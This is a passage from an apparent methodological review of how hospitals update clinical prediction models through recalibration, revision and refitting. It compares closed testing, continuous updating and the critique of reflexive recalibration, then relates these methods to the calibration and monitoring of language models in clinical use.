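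| Revision | 2, plus 1 for each revised effect | Also the values of the predictors concerned |
| Refitting | $m+1$ | Outcomes and every predictor |
| Refitting with $k$ added predictors | $m+k+1$ | Outcomes and every predictor, old and new |

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method for updating prediction models*, use "model revision" to mean re-estimating all coefficients. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* calls the same step "refitting", while Jenkins and colleagues reserve "model revision" for an update that also adds predictors. Here, revision means re-estimating some effects, and refitting means re-estimating all of them.

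In one example, Vergouwe and colleagues tested a model that predicted death within six months of a traumatic brain injury. The model was built on trial patients, and they tested it on 822 patients from a European survey. The calibration slope was 1.25, so the predictions were not extreme enough. Multiplying every coefficient by 1.25 raised the effect of ten years of age from 0.28 to 0.35, and refitting raised it to 0.42. But the coefficient for being able to obey commands, a good sign, went from −1.92 to −2.41 with rescaling and to −1.35 with refitting. Rescaling changes all the effects by the same factor, so it can improve the predictions overall while moving a single effect the wrong way.

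### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Suppose a hospital's readmission rate falls from 20% to 12% in a pure prevalence shift. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds then change by the same multiple, so every patient's log odds change by the same amount:

$$\text{logit}(0.12)-\text{logit}(0.20)=-1.992-(-1.386)=-0.606$$

A patient with an old prediction of 30% has log odds of −0.847. Adding −0.606 gives −1.453, which is a risk of about 19%. Without the correction, the nurses would still call everyone with a prediction of 20% or more, but a patient at that threshold would now have a risk of 12%. For patients at that threshold, the nurses would make about seven unnecessary calls for each useful one, although the hospital had agreed to four.

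This correction is convenient because the hospital needs only two event rates and doesn't have to match each patient's outcome to that patient's prediction. But the same fall in readmissions can have other causes, and then the correction does harm.

A hypothetical population has 1,000 patients of three kinds, and all patients of the same kind have the same risk of readmission. A new home-care service cuts that risk from 32% to 12% for patients with heart failure and doesn't change it for anyone else. This is a concept shift, and it too lowers the overall rate from 20% to 12%.

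| Patients | Old prediction | Risk now | After adding −0.606 | After a new intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 with heart failure | 32% | 12% | 20.4% | 14.8% |
| 300 others at higher risk | 18% | 18% | 10.7% | 11.9% |
| 300 others at lower risk | 6% | 6% | 3.4% | 8.3% |
| All 1,000 | 20% | 12% | 12.4% | 12.0% |

After the prevalence correction, the average prediction is almost right, but the prediction for every group is wrong, including for the 600 patients whose predictions were right before. The nurses would still call all 400 patients with heart failure, although every group's risk is now below 20%. Estimating a new intercept and slope helps a little, but it cannot change the order of the groups, so heart failure still ranks highest. Revision gives the right risk for all three groups by adding −1.24 to the log odds of the heart failure patients only.

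Suppose instead that the heart failure patients start going to a different hospital. This is a covariate shift. The readmission rate among the remaining 600 is again 12%, and the old model already predicts it correctly. Subtracting 0.606 from their log odds would lower their average prediction to 7%. A hospital can avoid this error by estimating $a$ from recent patients instead of calculating it from the two rates. The regression compares outcomes with the predictions for those same patients, so it would give an $a$ close to 0.

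Real data rarely show a pure prevalence shift. Vergouwe and colleagues applied a model that identifies indolent prostate cancers, which are unlikely to cause harm, from a clinical setting to a screening programme. Indolent cancers made up 20% of cancers in the clinical setting and 49% in the screening programme. The prevalence formula gives a correction of about 1.4 from those rates, but the correction that fitted the screened men was 2.58. The two groups must therefore have differed in more than the prevalence of indolent cancer.

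### Closed testing

Vergouwe and colleagues designed a procedure for choosing among a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, and a refit. It relies on the likelihood ratio test, which compares how well two versions of a model fit the same patients. The log-likelihood $\ell$ of a version is the sum, over patients, of the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what actually happened. A refitted model has the most freedom and always fits the recent patients at least as well as the simpler versions, so the test asks whether its advantage is larger than chance would explain:

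$$D=2\,(\ell_{\text{refitted}}-\ell_{\text{simpler}})$$

If the simpler version is adequate, $D$ roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra quantities that the refit estimates. For a model with $m$ coefficients, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a significance level, usually 5%.
2. Compare the refitted model with the original, using $m+1$ degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, keep the original and stop.
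3. Compare the refitted model with the version that has a new intercept, using $m$ degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, adopt the new intercept and stop.
4. Compare the refitted model with the version that has a new intercept and slope, using $m-1$ degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, adopt that version. Otherwise adopt the refit.

The closed procedure allows an update only if the comparison in step 2 is significant, which keeps the overall chance of a needless update near 5%. Testing each update separately against the original model would give three chances of a needless update. In simulations where the original model was correct, the closed procedure's rate of needless updates was 7% to 8% with five events per coefficient and 5% to 6% with twenty.

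The prostate model had seven coefficients, and the screening data covered 278 men. Step 2 gave $D=326$ on 8 degrees of freedom, overwhelming evidence that the model needed updating. Step 3 gave 7.3 on 7 degrees of freedom (p = 0.40), so the procedure changed only the intercept. Refitting would have overfitted the model, with the new coefficients capturing chance features of these men. Vergouwe and colleagues estimated by resampling that the refitted model would have a calibration slope of 0.86 in new patients, or 0.76 if it were refitted on only the first 100 men. The original coefficients with a new intercept had a slope of 1.01.

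In the brain injury data, all three comparisons were significant and the procedure chose the refit. In smaller samples drawn from the same data, it mostly kept the original model or recalibrated it. The update became more extensive as the evidence accumulated, as the researchers wanted.

In the third, less reassuring example, a Rotterdam hospital had a model that predicted serious bacterial infection in children with fever. The model was nearly well calibrated in 2,019 later patients, with an intercept of −0.18 and a slope of 0.96. The procedure still selected a refit, with a p-value of 0.001 at each step. The refit raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.77, and its estimated slope in new patients was 0.94, no better than before. A significant difference shows that some coefficients have changed, but replacing all of them may still not help anyone. A hospital using the procedure would do well to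 set a minimum worthwhile improvement beforehand, much as Dolin and colleagues recommend for monitoring.

### A test that also works for machine learning

Closed testing requires counting a model's coefficients, and a random forest has none. In 2019, Davis proposed a nonparametric test that compares predictions instead, so it works for any model of a yes-or-no outcome. It starts from a bootstrap sample, a set of patients drawn at random, with replacement, from the recent data. The analyst fits every candidate update, from a new intercept to a full refit, to that sample and scores its predictions on the patients who were not drawn, which penalises overfitting. Repeating this many times shows how much each update's accuracy varies by chance, and the test recommends the simplest update that is not significantly less accurate than the best one.

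In simulations, the recommendations mostly matched the kind of shift:

| Simulated change | Usual recommendation |
|---|---|
| None | No update |
| Mix of patients | No update, or a modest recalibration |
| Outcome rate | New intercept |
| Relation between predictors and outcome | Refit |

The recommended updates calibrated the models as well as more complex updates did, or better. The test was more conservative on two models built from VA hospital admissions. When the update sets were small, it recommended simpler updates than those that turned out to be ideal for later patients. This happens because the test guards against overfitting, and a small sample rarely provides enough evidence that a refit is worthwhile.

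In their study of VA surgery, Davis and colleagues paired this test with an alarm for drift. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarises another study, of kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation, which compared the approach with leaving the model alone and with refitting it every year. Over six years, the approach refitted the model once, recalibrated it twice and provided superior calibration. It therefore made fewer and smaller changes than yearly refitting, with no loss of calibration. Fewer refits also mean fewer new models to validate and for clinicians to get used to.

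### Updating again and again on lung-transplant data

Choosing the right update every quarter for years is harder than choosing it once, because each new version builds on the last. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) compared five strategies for repeated updating in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, using data on US lung transplants. All five started from the same model of death within a year of transplant, built from 2,853 patients in 2007–2009, of whom 17.8% died. The study then covered 10,948 transplants in 2010–2015, when 13.2% of patients died. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. They updated the model on one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's.

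The table gives their results and the calibration slope for updates every two years. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

| Strategy | Updates when quarterly | Brier score | AUROC | Slope, quarterly | Slope, every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| New intercept | 24 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
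| New intercept and slope | 24 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Closed testing | 12 | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Refit | 24 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

Quarterly refitting performed very poorly. The calibration slope was 0.02, so differences between patients' predictions barely reflected differences in their risks. Each refit estimated 15 parameters from about 60 deaths. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had a large rise in creatinine, a marker of kidney function, so the data contained no information about that coefficient. When each quarterly refit used two years of patients, the slope rose to 0.76.

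Closed testing did slightly better than constant refitting. Schnellinger and colleagues report that, with one quarter of data at a time, closed testing left the model unchanged 12 times, changed the intercept 3 times, changed the intercept and slope 4 times and refitted the model 5 times. Those five refits probably explain the poor slope. A bad refit replaces the coefficients on which every later recalibration depends, and it stays in use until another test rejects it. The chi-squared approximation behind the test is also least reliable with 60 deaths and 15 numbers to estimate.

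The simplest strategy performed best here partly because mortality fell, and a new intercept is the right correction for a general fall in risk. Schnellinger and colleagues warn that the result may not hold where the predictors change as well. The study also gave every strategy an advantage that no hospital would have, because it updated the model on one quarter's transplants and applied it to the next quarter's. The one-year outcomes from the first quarter would not be known for another year, so in practice even the quarterly updates would always be more than a year behind.

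Other work supports caution with small samples. Van Hoorde, Vergouwe and colleagues (2013), in *Simple dichotomous updating methods improved the validity of polytomous prediction models*, found that redeveloping models with several possible outcomes gave unstable results. They preferred recalibration but allowed that larger datasets could justify more extensive updating. Nieboer, Vergouwe and colleagues (2016), in *Improving prediction models with new markers*, similarly found that re-estimating all the coefficients when adding a new predictor led to overfitting. The most consistent approach combined the new patients with the original data and statistically filled in the new marker's missing values, which requires access to the original data.

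The readmission hospital would need far less data to update the intercept than to refit the model. With one month's 1,000 discharges, including 160 readmissions, it could estimate a new intercept to within about ±0.18. For a patient with a corrected risk of 20%, that is a range of 17% to 23%. Refitting a model with 30 coefficients, at 20 readmissions per coefficient, would take 600 readmissions, or nearly four months of discharges, and the population might change again during that time.

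### The case against automatic recalibration

All of these procedures respond to a calibration error with a mathematical adjustment. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to "reflexive recalibration", which they define as any adjustment made in response to miscalibration without considering its causes.

The argument for investigating miscalibration before adjusting a model rests on three premises. First, the cause can lie in the patients, in how a hospital measures or records things, or in the definition of the outcome. Second, the right response depends on the cause, and may be to fit a new intercept, repair the data, or leave the model alone. Third, the size and shape of the calibration error do not reveal the cause.

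Several published cases support the first two premises. Researchers found that a family history of prostate cancer had a larger coefficient in clinical practice than in research studies. Researchers following a protocol record nearly every affected relative, while clinicians tend to note only striking cases, such as an aggressive cancer in a young brother. Any hospital can correct for this without collecting new data by using the coefficient that suits the way it takes the history. In another case, a model of cardiometabolic disease predicted too many cases because its developers had defined cardiovascular disease differently from the researchers who tested it. A new intercept would have hidden the mismatch. Swaminathan and colleagues also cite two dementia models whose predictions remained too extreme after researchers re-estimated the intercept.

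They especially criticize adjusting models separately for ethnic groups. Researchers recalibrated the Framingham model of heart disease for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women, among others, without discussing why it had overestimated their risk. Giving a group its own intercept amounts to adding a coefficient for race, which now usually requires a strong causal reason.

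Their main illustration is an invented model of cancer recurrence, Model X, from Hospital A. Model X is miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently, so Hospital B recalibrates it to make Model X\*. The table lists their five scenarios and the model they recommend in each. The last column shows only whether Model X\* suits Hospital B's own patients.

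| Pathology practice | Recommended model | Does X\* suit Hospital B? |
|---|---|---|
| A is typical and B is an outlier | X in most hospitals | Yes |
| B is typical and A is an outlier | X\* in most hospitals | Yes |
| Both practices are common | Whichever matches the hospital's practice | Yes |
| Three practices are common | X, X\* or a third model | Yes |
| A is typical and B is about to adopt its practice | X, even at B | Only until B switches |

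Swaminathan and colleagues conclude that using Model X\* would probably cause harm in the first and last scenarios. In the first, the harm arises only if other hospitals adopt Model X\*. Hospital B's own patients get better predictions from it as long as the pathologists keep their habits. The argument is therefore strong against publishing a recalibrated model for general use, but weaker against recalibrating a model for one hospital's own use. The last scenario does count against local recalibration, and no calibration test could detect the problem because it depends on the pathology department's plans.

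When a new laboratory code at the Mayo Clinic cut off troponin results from its model, the right response was to link the code to the old variable rather than recalibrate the model. If the missing results had lowered the predictions and the team had responded with a new intercept, everyone's predictions would have risen, including those of patients who had never needed the test. Predictions for patients with abnormal results would still have been too low. Once somebody repaired the link, the new intercept would have made the predictions too high.

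They also doubt that "local" recalibration has a clear meaning. Patients in London may differ more from those in north-east England than from those in Paris, so a national or regional correction can be arbitrary. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and a separate validation study in each would cost too much. This objection is weaker where software already stores every prediction and readmissions appear in the records. It still applies to small units, which will never have enough events to estimate even an intercept well.

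Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration after an investigation. They acknowledge that hospitals may lack the time, data or expertise to find every cause, but argue that a partial explanation still helps. They do not say what should happen to the predictions during the investigation.

### Models that update continuously

*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* made nearly the opposite case four years earlier, in 2021. The commentary starts with the problems caused by delay. EuroSCORE II appeared some 13 years after the original heart-surgery model, and by the time a late validation shows that a model is miscalibrated, clinicians may have acted on many wrong predictions. The commentary therefore proposes "living" models, which adapt as new data arrive. Researchers would then validate the updating system as a whole instead of each version it produces.

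The simplest living model includes the calendar date as a predictor, so that the intercept changes steadily with time. A more flexible kind uses Bayesian updating. It treats the current coefficients as a prior, meaning a starting estimate with a stated uncertainty, and combines them with each new batch of patients. To stop old data from dominating, the method enlarges the uncertainty before each update:

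$$R_t=\frac{\varphi_{t-1}}{\lambda}$$

Here $\varphi_{t-1}$ is the variance of the coefficients after the last update, $R_t$ is their variance just before the new data arrive, and $\lambda$ is a forgetting factor slightly below 1. Jenkins and colleagues found a study with monthly data that used 0.99. At this value, a month's data lose half their weight after 69 months, so the model follows slow trends, but data from before a sudden change still influence it for years. A lower $\lambda$ reduces the weight of old data faster but makes the coefficients noisier. Jenkins and colleagues list choosing $\lambda$ and handling sudden changes as unsolved problems.

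There is decent evidence that updating a model regularly is better than never updating it. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (Tanner, Keogh and colleagues, 2023) compared Bayesian updating, recalibration and refitting. In simulations with changing death rates, all three gave better calibration than leaving the model alone. *Implementation of a dynamic model* (Tanner and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of updating a model of five-year survival in cystic fibrosis over a ten-year period. The proactive approach was to test possible updates whenever new data arrived, and the reactive approach was to wait until performance declined or the structure of the model changed. With either approach, the model performed better overall than it did without updates.

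These comparisons show that an updated model usually predicts better than a neglected one, but none of them tests continuous updating against investigation followed by a targeted correction, which is the question Swaminathan and colleagues raise. If a fault stopped troponin results from reaching a continuously updated model, the model would gradually learn to predict without them. Its calibration would recover while the fault remained, and faster adaptation would leave less time for anyone to notice the fault.

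The 2021 commentary acknowledges other drawbacks. A patient whose condition has not changed can get a different risk estimate from one visit to the next because the model has been updated. Each version is in use so briefly that it can be tested only on the next patient. The constant updates rely on routine records, which tend to have more gaps and errors than research data. Some uses need a fixed model, such as comparing hospitals' results after adjusting for how ill their patients were. The Covid-19 study of self-updating models adds that the data pipelines and retraining scripts also need maintenance and monitoring.

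The two positions are easier to reconcile for small updates than for large ones. A new intercept is one number, which a hospital can record, explain and remove if the problem turns out to be a broken laboratory feed. Checking the inputs for such a fault may take a day, so the hospital can do it before making even this small change. Updates from a system that continually re-estimates every coefficient are much harder to reverse, because later versions are also fitted to the faulty data.

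## What the three updates mean for a foundation model

When a vendor hosts a language model, the hospital cannot see or edit its billions of weights. The hospital can still adjust the outputs, rewrite the instructions or switch to another model, which roughly correspond to recalibration, revision and refitting. How closely they correspond depends on what the model produces, because some outputs have no calibration to restore.

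### Probabilities, categories and free text

A language model can supply a probability in several ways. One uses its token probabilities. A token is a word or part of a word, and at each step the model gives every possible next token a score. If the prompt asks whether a patient will be readmitted and offers the answers "A" for yes and "B" for no, software can convert the two scores $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ into a probability:

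$$p=\frac{e^{\ell_A/T}}{e^{\ell_A/T}+e^{\ell_B/T}}$$

A "temperature" $T$ above 1 makes the result less extreme. Alternatively, software can prompt the model to write a percentage as text. It can also submit the same question many times, with some randomness in the wording of the answers, and use the share of "yes" answers.

Pretraining calibrates a model's token probabilities to how often words follow one another in text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) explains why training on next-word prediction should keep this kind of calibration error small. A model with well-calibrated token probabilities can still misjudge how often patients like those described in the text return to hospital.

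Repeated sampling has a similar weakness, because it measures a model's consistency rather than its accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023) asked a language model 100 times for the probability of pneumonia in one case. Half of the answers fell between 69% and 78%, but the reference range was 25% to 42%. The clinicians did no better, with a median of 80%. Newer models can be more consistent. *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications* (2026) repeated GPT-5's predictions and found that the standard deviation for the same patient averaged only about two percentage points.

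The hospital can check a risk score's calibration in the usual way, however it obtains the score. A few of these scores, though, don't behave like probabilities. RAVEN, a model pretrained on health records, scores each time horizon separately, so it can give a patient a higher risk of dementia within two years than within five. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) therefore recommends reading RAVEN's raw scores as a ranking.

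Other systems return only a category. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* (2026) prompted GPT-4o to read a patient's first-day note and answer only "Yes" or "No" on the risk of death in hospital. Such an answer gives no probability to check for calibration. The hospital can count how many flagged patients die and how many deaths the model misses, but it can't tell a patient who barely qualifies for a "Yes" from one who is almost certain to die, and it can't adjust the threshold for flagging patients.

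If the vendor also supplies token probabilities, a hospital can again check calibration, this time by comparing the model's confidence in its answers with how often those answers are correct. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 exam questions. All nine stated high confidence whether they were right or wrong. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.87 for GPT-4o against 0.70 for its stated confidence. The study excluded Claude and Gemini because their APIs did not return token probabilities at the time, so a hospital can use this method only if its vendor allows it.

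With such a confidence score, a hospital can accept answers above a threshold and send the rest to a clinician. The number of checked cases limits what it can promise about the accepted answers. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) gives the limit for the best possible result, in which the check finds no disagreements at all. With 1,250 cases, 50 candidate thresholds and 90% confidence overall, the lowest error rate that the hospital can guarantee is

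$$1-\left(\frac{0.10}{50}\right)^{1/1250}\approx 0.5\%$$

With 250 cases, the same formula gives about 2.5%.

Calibration mostly doesn't apply to free text, because a discharge summary has many acceptable wordings and no single outcome to compare with a prediction. A hospital can count errors instead. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) describe ChatEHR, a Stanford system that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record. They split 719 of its summaries into single claims and compared each with the record. The average summary had 0.73 claims with no basis in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it.

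A threshold can also limit some errors in text. *CARE* (2026) tunes one to keep the rate of omissions in medical summaries below a chosen limit. When the researchers applied thresholds tuned on one dataset to another, 19 of 20 transfers stayed within the 15% limit and the other reached 15.5%. The formal guarantee no longer holds after such a transfer, and the researchers recommend retuning the threshold. A hospital can track these error rates for drift, but updating an intercept cannot correct a wrong potassium value in a summary.

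### How well calibrated the probabilities are

Most studies of clinical language models report discrimination and pay little attention to calibration, as *CURA* (2026) points out. Those that check calibration often use the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, analysts group patients by predicted risk, take the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An ECE of 0.10 means the groups' predictions are off by about ten percentage points on average.

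*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, on 660 hospital patients whose diagnoses physicians had confirmed from the charts. The token probabilities all fell between 0.323 and 0.337, so the models in effect gave every patient a one-in-three chance of having each condition. For sepsis, which 43% of the patients had, this was close enough that the expected calibration error was only 0.07. For heart failure, which 11% had, the error was 0.21 for one model and 0.25 for the other. The token probabilities ranked patients no better than chance, so the low error for sepsis does not mean the models could tell which patients had it.

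*Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a conventional machine learning model on 1,500 patients from each of two hospitals. For discharge within 24 hours, GPT-4 had a Brier score of 0.251, where lower is better. The conventional model scored 0.134, and predicting a 50% chance for every patient would have scored 0.25.

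Vendors have since replaced all of these models. *ClinicRealm* (2026) reports results from newer models that challenge the assumption that language models are worse than locally trained models at clinical prediction. In *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (2026), GPT-based models discriminated about as well as an established score for brain haemorrhage. Calibration has not improved as much as discrimination.

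The clearest case is *MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026), an open model with 9 billion parameters that reads a patient's record and returns token probabilities without writing any text. On admissions to a Boston hospital, it predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.926, against 0.902 for a conventional model trained on up to 1,000 local patients. But its average predicted risk was 31.2%, while only 2.6% of the patients died. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.286 for death and 0.272 for 30-day readmission. On medical exam questions its ECE was between 0.03 and 0.06, so good calibration on exams is little evidence of good calibration on patients. The AUROC may also be inflated, because the researchers had adapted the model on notes from the same hospital's database.

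Training on local patients does not by itself make a model well calibrated. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned on one hospital's records to predict type 2 diabetes within a year. The model's raw token probabilities averaged 21.3%, while about 6% of patients developed the disease.

Changing the prompt can also change how many patients a model flags. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.3 Instant for the probability of death in 435 intensive care patients with brain haemorrhage, of whom 86 died. The four prompts differed in whether they included example cases and instructions to reason step by step. The AUROC varied little across prompts, from 0.861 to 0.874, but at a threshold of 50%, the model flagged about 192 patients with one prompt and about 301 with another.

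They did no formal calibration analysis and warn against treating the results as one. Still, we can estimate a minimum average prediction from their figures. If 301 of 435 patients have predictions of at least 50%, the average is at least 35%, but only 20% of patients died. The same arithmetic shows that all four prompts overestimated risk. The worst-performing prompt was at a disadvantage because all of its example patients had died.

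Some results are better. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2026), a language model's calibration was limited but acceptable, with a slight tendency to overestimate. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) reported realistic survival estimates for cancer patients, but calibration depended on the cohort and a conventional model ranked patients better. Overall, a hospital should expect the raw probabilities to be wrong, probably too high, until its own outcomes show otherwise.

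### Matching the three updates

| Classical update | Counterpart | Who can do it | Data needed | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | A correction to the probability, or a new threshold | The hospital, if its software receives the output first; otherwise the vendor | Outputs and outcomes | Yes, at once |
| Revision | A new prompt, new examples or different retrieved records | Whoever controls the prompt and the retrieval | None to write it, but labelled cases to test it | Yes, if the model is still the same |
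| Revision | A small adapter | Whoever has the weights, or a customer of a vendor that offers fine-tuning | Tens to thousands of labelled cases | Yes, by removing it |
| Refitting | Retraining the model, or replacing it | Usually the vendor; a hospital that runs its own model or can choose among several | From none (replacement) to hundreds of thousands of labelled notes | Only while the old version is available |

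Recalibration carries over best because it adjusts only the model's outputs. Lee and colleagues fitted a new intercept and slope to MedJev's log odds, which machine learning researchers call Platt scaling. The ECE for death fell from 0.286 to 0.007, and the AUROC stayed the same.

They also report that 50 labelled patients were enough to bring the ECE down to about 0.03. This is less impressive than it sounds, because when 2.6% of patients die, predicting a risk of zero for everyone gives an ECE of 0.026. Fifty patients would include about one death, and even 200 would include about five. With five deaths, the uncertainty in the intercept is about ±0.9, so a corrected risk of 2.6% could be anything from 1% to 6%. A hospital should count events rather than patients, as it would for a regression model.

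Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, show that correcting a model's probabilities can make decisions worse when data are scarce. They gave GPT-4o and a Llama model 10 to 50 example patients in the prompt and used the same patients to fit the correction. The raw probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. Platt scaling improved the Brier score but compressed all the predictions into a narrow range. In two of the three datasets, decisions based on the corrected probabilities were less useful than decisions based on the raw ones. A more flexible correction curve did better than Platt scaling.

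Hospitals have gained the most freedom in revision. They cannot change how much weight the model gives to heart failure, but they can tell it about a new home-care service, add recent cases to the prompt or retrieve different records. Kellogg and colleagues recommend trying such fixes before modifying the model itself.

An adapter goes further by adding a small set of weights, which developers train while leaving the model's own weights unchanged. Light fine-tuning can work with few cases. *Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models With Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* used only 20 labelled reports to adapt an open model that detects heart disease in children, and calibration was good across age groups. Methods that work inside the model, including *CURA*'s calibration method, require full access to the weights, which most commercial models don't provide.

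Refitting is possible for a hospital with money and staff. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Lang1, a model built at NYU Langone, which had earlier built NYUTron. Training the 1-billion-parameter version took about 30 days on 64 high-end processors and cost roughly $180,000. The team then fine-tuned it on as many as 362,259 labelled discharge notes. Most hospitals will replace a model instead. Stanford's clinicians can already choose among 18 models from five suppliers, according to Shah and colleagues.

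Retraining a foundation model also carries a risk that regression models largely lack. Guan and colleagues describe "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model trained on new data gets worse at what it had learned before, such as recognising rare conditions.

### Where the match fails

The classical methods for choosing an update require the old model to be a special case of the new one. Closed testing compares log-likelihoods and judges the difference by the number of extra coefficients. A new prompt has no such number. If the model returns probabilities, the hospital can still calculate how well each prompt predicted the outcomes, but it can't use a chi-squared distribution to calculate how large a gain to expect by chance. Someone who tries 20 prompts on the same 200 patients and keeps the best one has overfitted, and nobody can calculate from the prompt by how much.

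Davis's nonparametric test seems a better candidate because it uses only predictions. However, it has to repeat each update on many resampled sets of patients. Software can re-estimate an intercept a thousand times, but a person who wrote a prompt after reading 50 charts can't write a new one for each sample. The practical substitute is to test the finished prompt on patients whose charts the writer didn't read.

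A prompt edit can also affect patients it has nothing to do with. In a regression model, changing the coefficient for heart failure doesn't change predictions for patients without heart failure. But a language model processes the whole prompt for every patient, so a new sentence about heart failure might change predictions for people with pneumonia. Gao and colleagues found that a small edit had an unexpectedly large effect. When they asked Llama for a percentage, its ECE for heart failure was 0.77, and it fell to 0.01 after they added each patient's sex to the description.

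Finally, the largest update to a regression model needs the most data, but the largest update to a language model, replacing it entirely, may take one line of code and no local data. A shortage of outcome data used to discourage hospitals from making large changes, but it doesn't discourage them from making large changes to language models.

### Should monitoring follow capabilities?

Kellogg and colleagues think that the difference between the two kinds of model calls for a different kind of monitoring. Their argument runs as follows:

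1. A conventional model learns one task from a defined population and always overfits it to some extent, so it gets worse when the population changes.
2. A general-purpose language model was not trained for any specific task in any given population, and most clinical uses are already outside its training data.
3. Nobody can therefore assume that a change in the population will make it worse.
4. Different uses of a model rely on the same capabilities, such as summarising, extracting information or translating, so they share weaknesses.
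5. Hospitals should therefore monitor capabilities across uses rather than each use separately.

The first premise is too strong. Conventional models often drift, but in the VA data, the neural network and random forest that predicted kidney injury stayed fairly stable for years.

The second claim is right about a general model that a hospital only prompts, but wrong about the deployed system. The hospital used local patients to choose the system's threshold, fit its correction and perhaps pick its example cases, so those parts have a training population even if the model has none. If the patients change, those parts can become out of date while the model behaves as before.

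The third premise follows from the second, but it doesn't justify assuming that a model's performance will stay stable, only that we can't assume it will decay. Kellogg and colleagues themselves expect a language model to "behave differently across populations in ways that are not necessarily predictable", which is a reason to check it whenever the population changes. Its medical knowledge can also go out of date. Guan and colleagues give the examples of outdated diagnostic criteria and new diseases such as Covid-19.

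The fourth premise is the most useful. Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft consultation notes and write discharge instructions. Reviewers occasionally find information missing from each type of document, but too rarely to notice a pattern in any one. Pooling the reports reveals that the omissions occur when the input is too long, and shortening the input fixes the problem in all three.

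Pooling reviews from different uses of a model can make a problem easier to detect if it affects every use, but harder if it affects only one. Suppose reviewers check 100 outputs a month from each of three uses and normally find omissions in 2% of them. If the rate doubles everywhere, each use has 4 omissions instead of 2, which is 1.4 standard deviations above normal and easy to dismiss. The pooled count rises from 6 to 12, which is 2.5 standard deviations above normal. But if the rate doubles only for discharge instructions, the pooled count rises from 6 to 8, or 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 1.4 for discharge instructions alone. The detector for the VA surgery models had the same weakness when it pooled men and women.

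Pooling works poorly for predicted risks. Kellogg and colleagues place outcome prediction under "classification", together with medical coding and sorting patients' messages, and their nine monitoring dimensions do not include calibration. At a single hospital, MedJev's expected calibration error was 0.08 for admission from the emergency department and 0.29 for death, so a pooled figure would not describe either outcome accurately.

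They accept that very high-risk uses, such as treatment recommendations that no human checks, still need individual monitoring, and they expect these to be a minority. I would also individually monitor every output that a hospital compares with a threshold. Capability-based monitoring is good for finding shared faults in text, but each predicted outcome needs its own calibration chart.

### Models pretrained on health records

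The second premise also fails for foundation models trained on patients' records, because these models do have a training population that later patients can differ from. The best recent test is Jiang and colleagues' evaluation of Lang1 on notes from 2024, later than anything in its pretraining data. The five tasks included predicting readmission and death in hospital. After fine-tuning, Lang1 had an average AUROC of 85.2% and was well calibrated on all five. GPT-4o, with probabilities estimated by repeated sampling, had an average AUROC of 59.5%.

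Lang1 also transferred well to another hospital. On readmissions at a Boston hospital, the version fine-tuned in New York had an AUROC only 1.2 points below that of the version fine-tuned on the Boston data. But these results mostly concern one step forward in time, and the Boston comparison measures ranking, so they don't show how calibration changes over five or ten years, which the VA studies measured for older models. NYUTron's decline on later notes shows that training on records doesn't prevent drift.

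Before fine-tuning, Lang1 predicted outcomes about as well as chance, however many notes it was pretrained on. So its good calibration came from labelled local outcomes, which recalibration also needs. Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, compared six foundation models on more than 6 million patients and found that calibration was worse when labelled data were limited. The models could also perform poorly on rare outcomes. A hospital that adopts a foundation model still has to collect outcomes and watch for drift, much as it would with a regression model.

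### A correction that outlives its model

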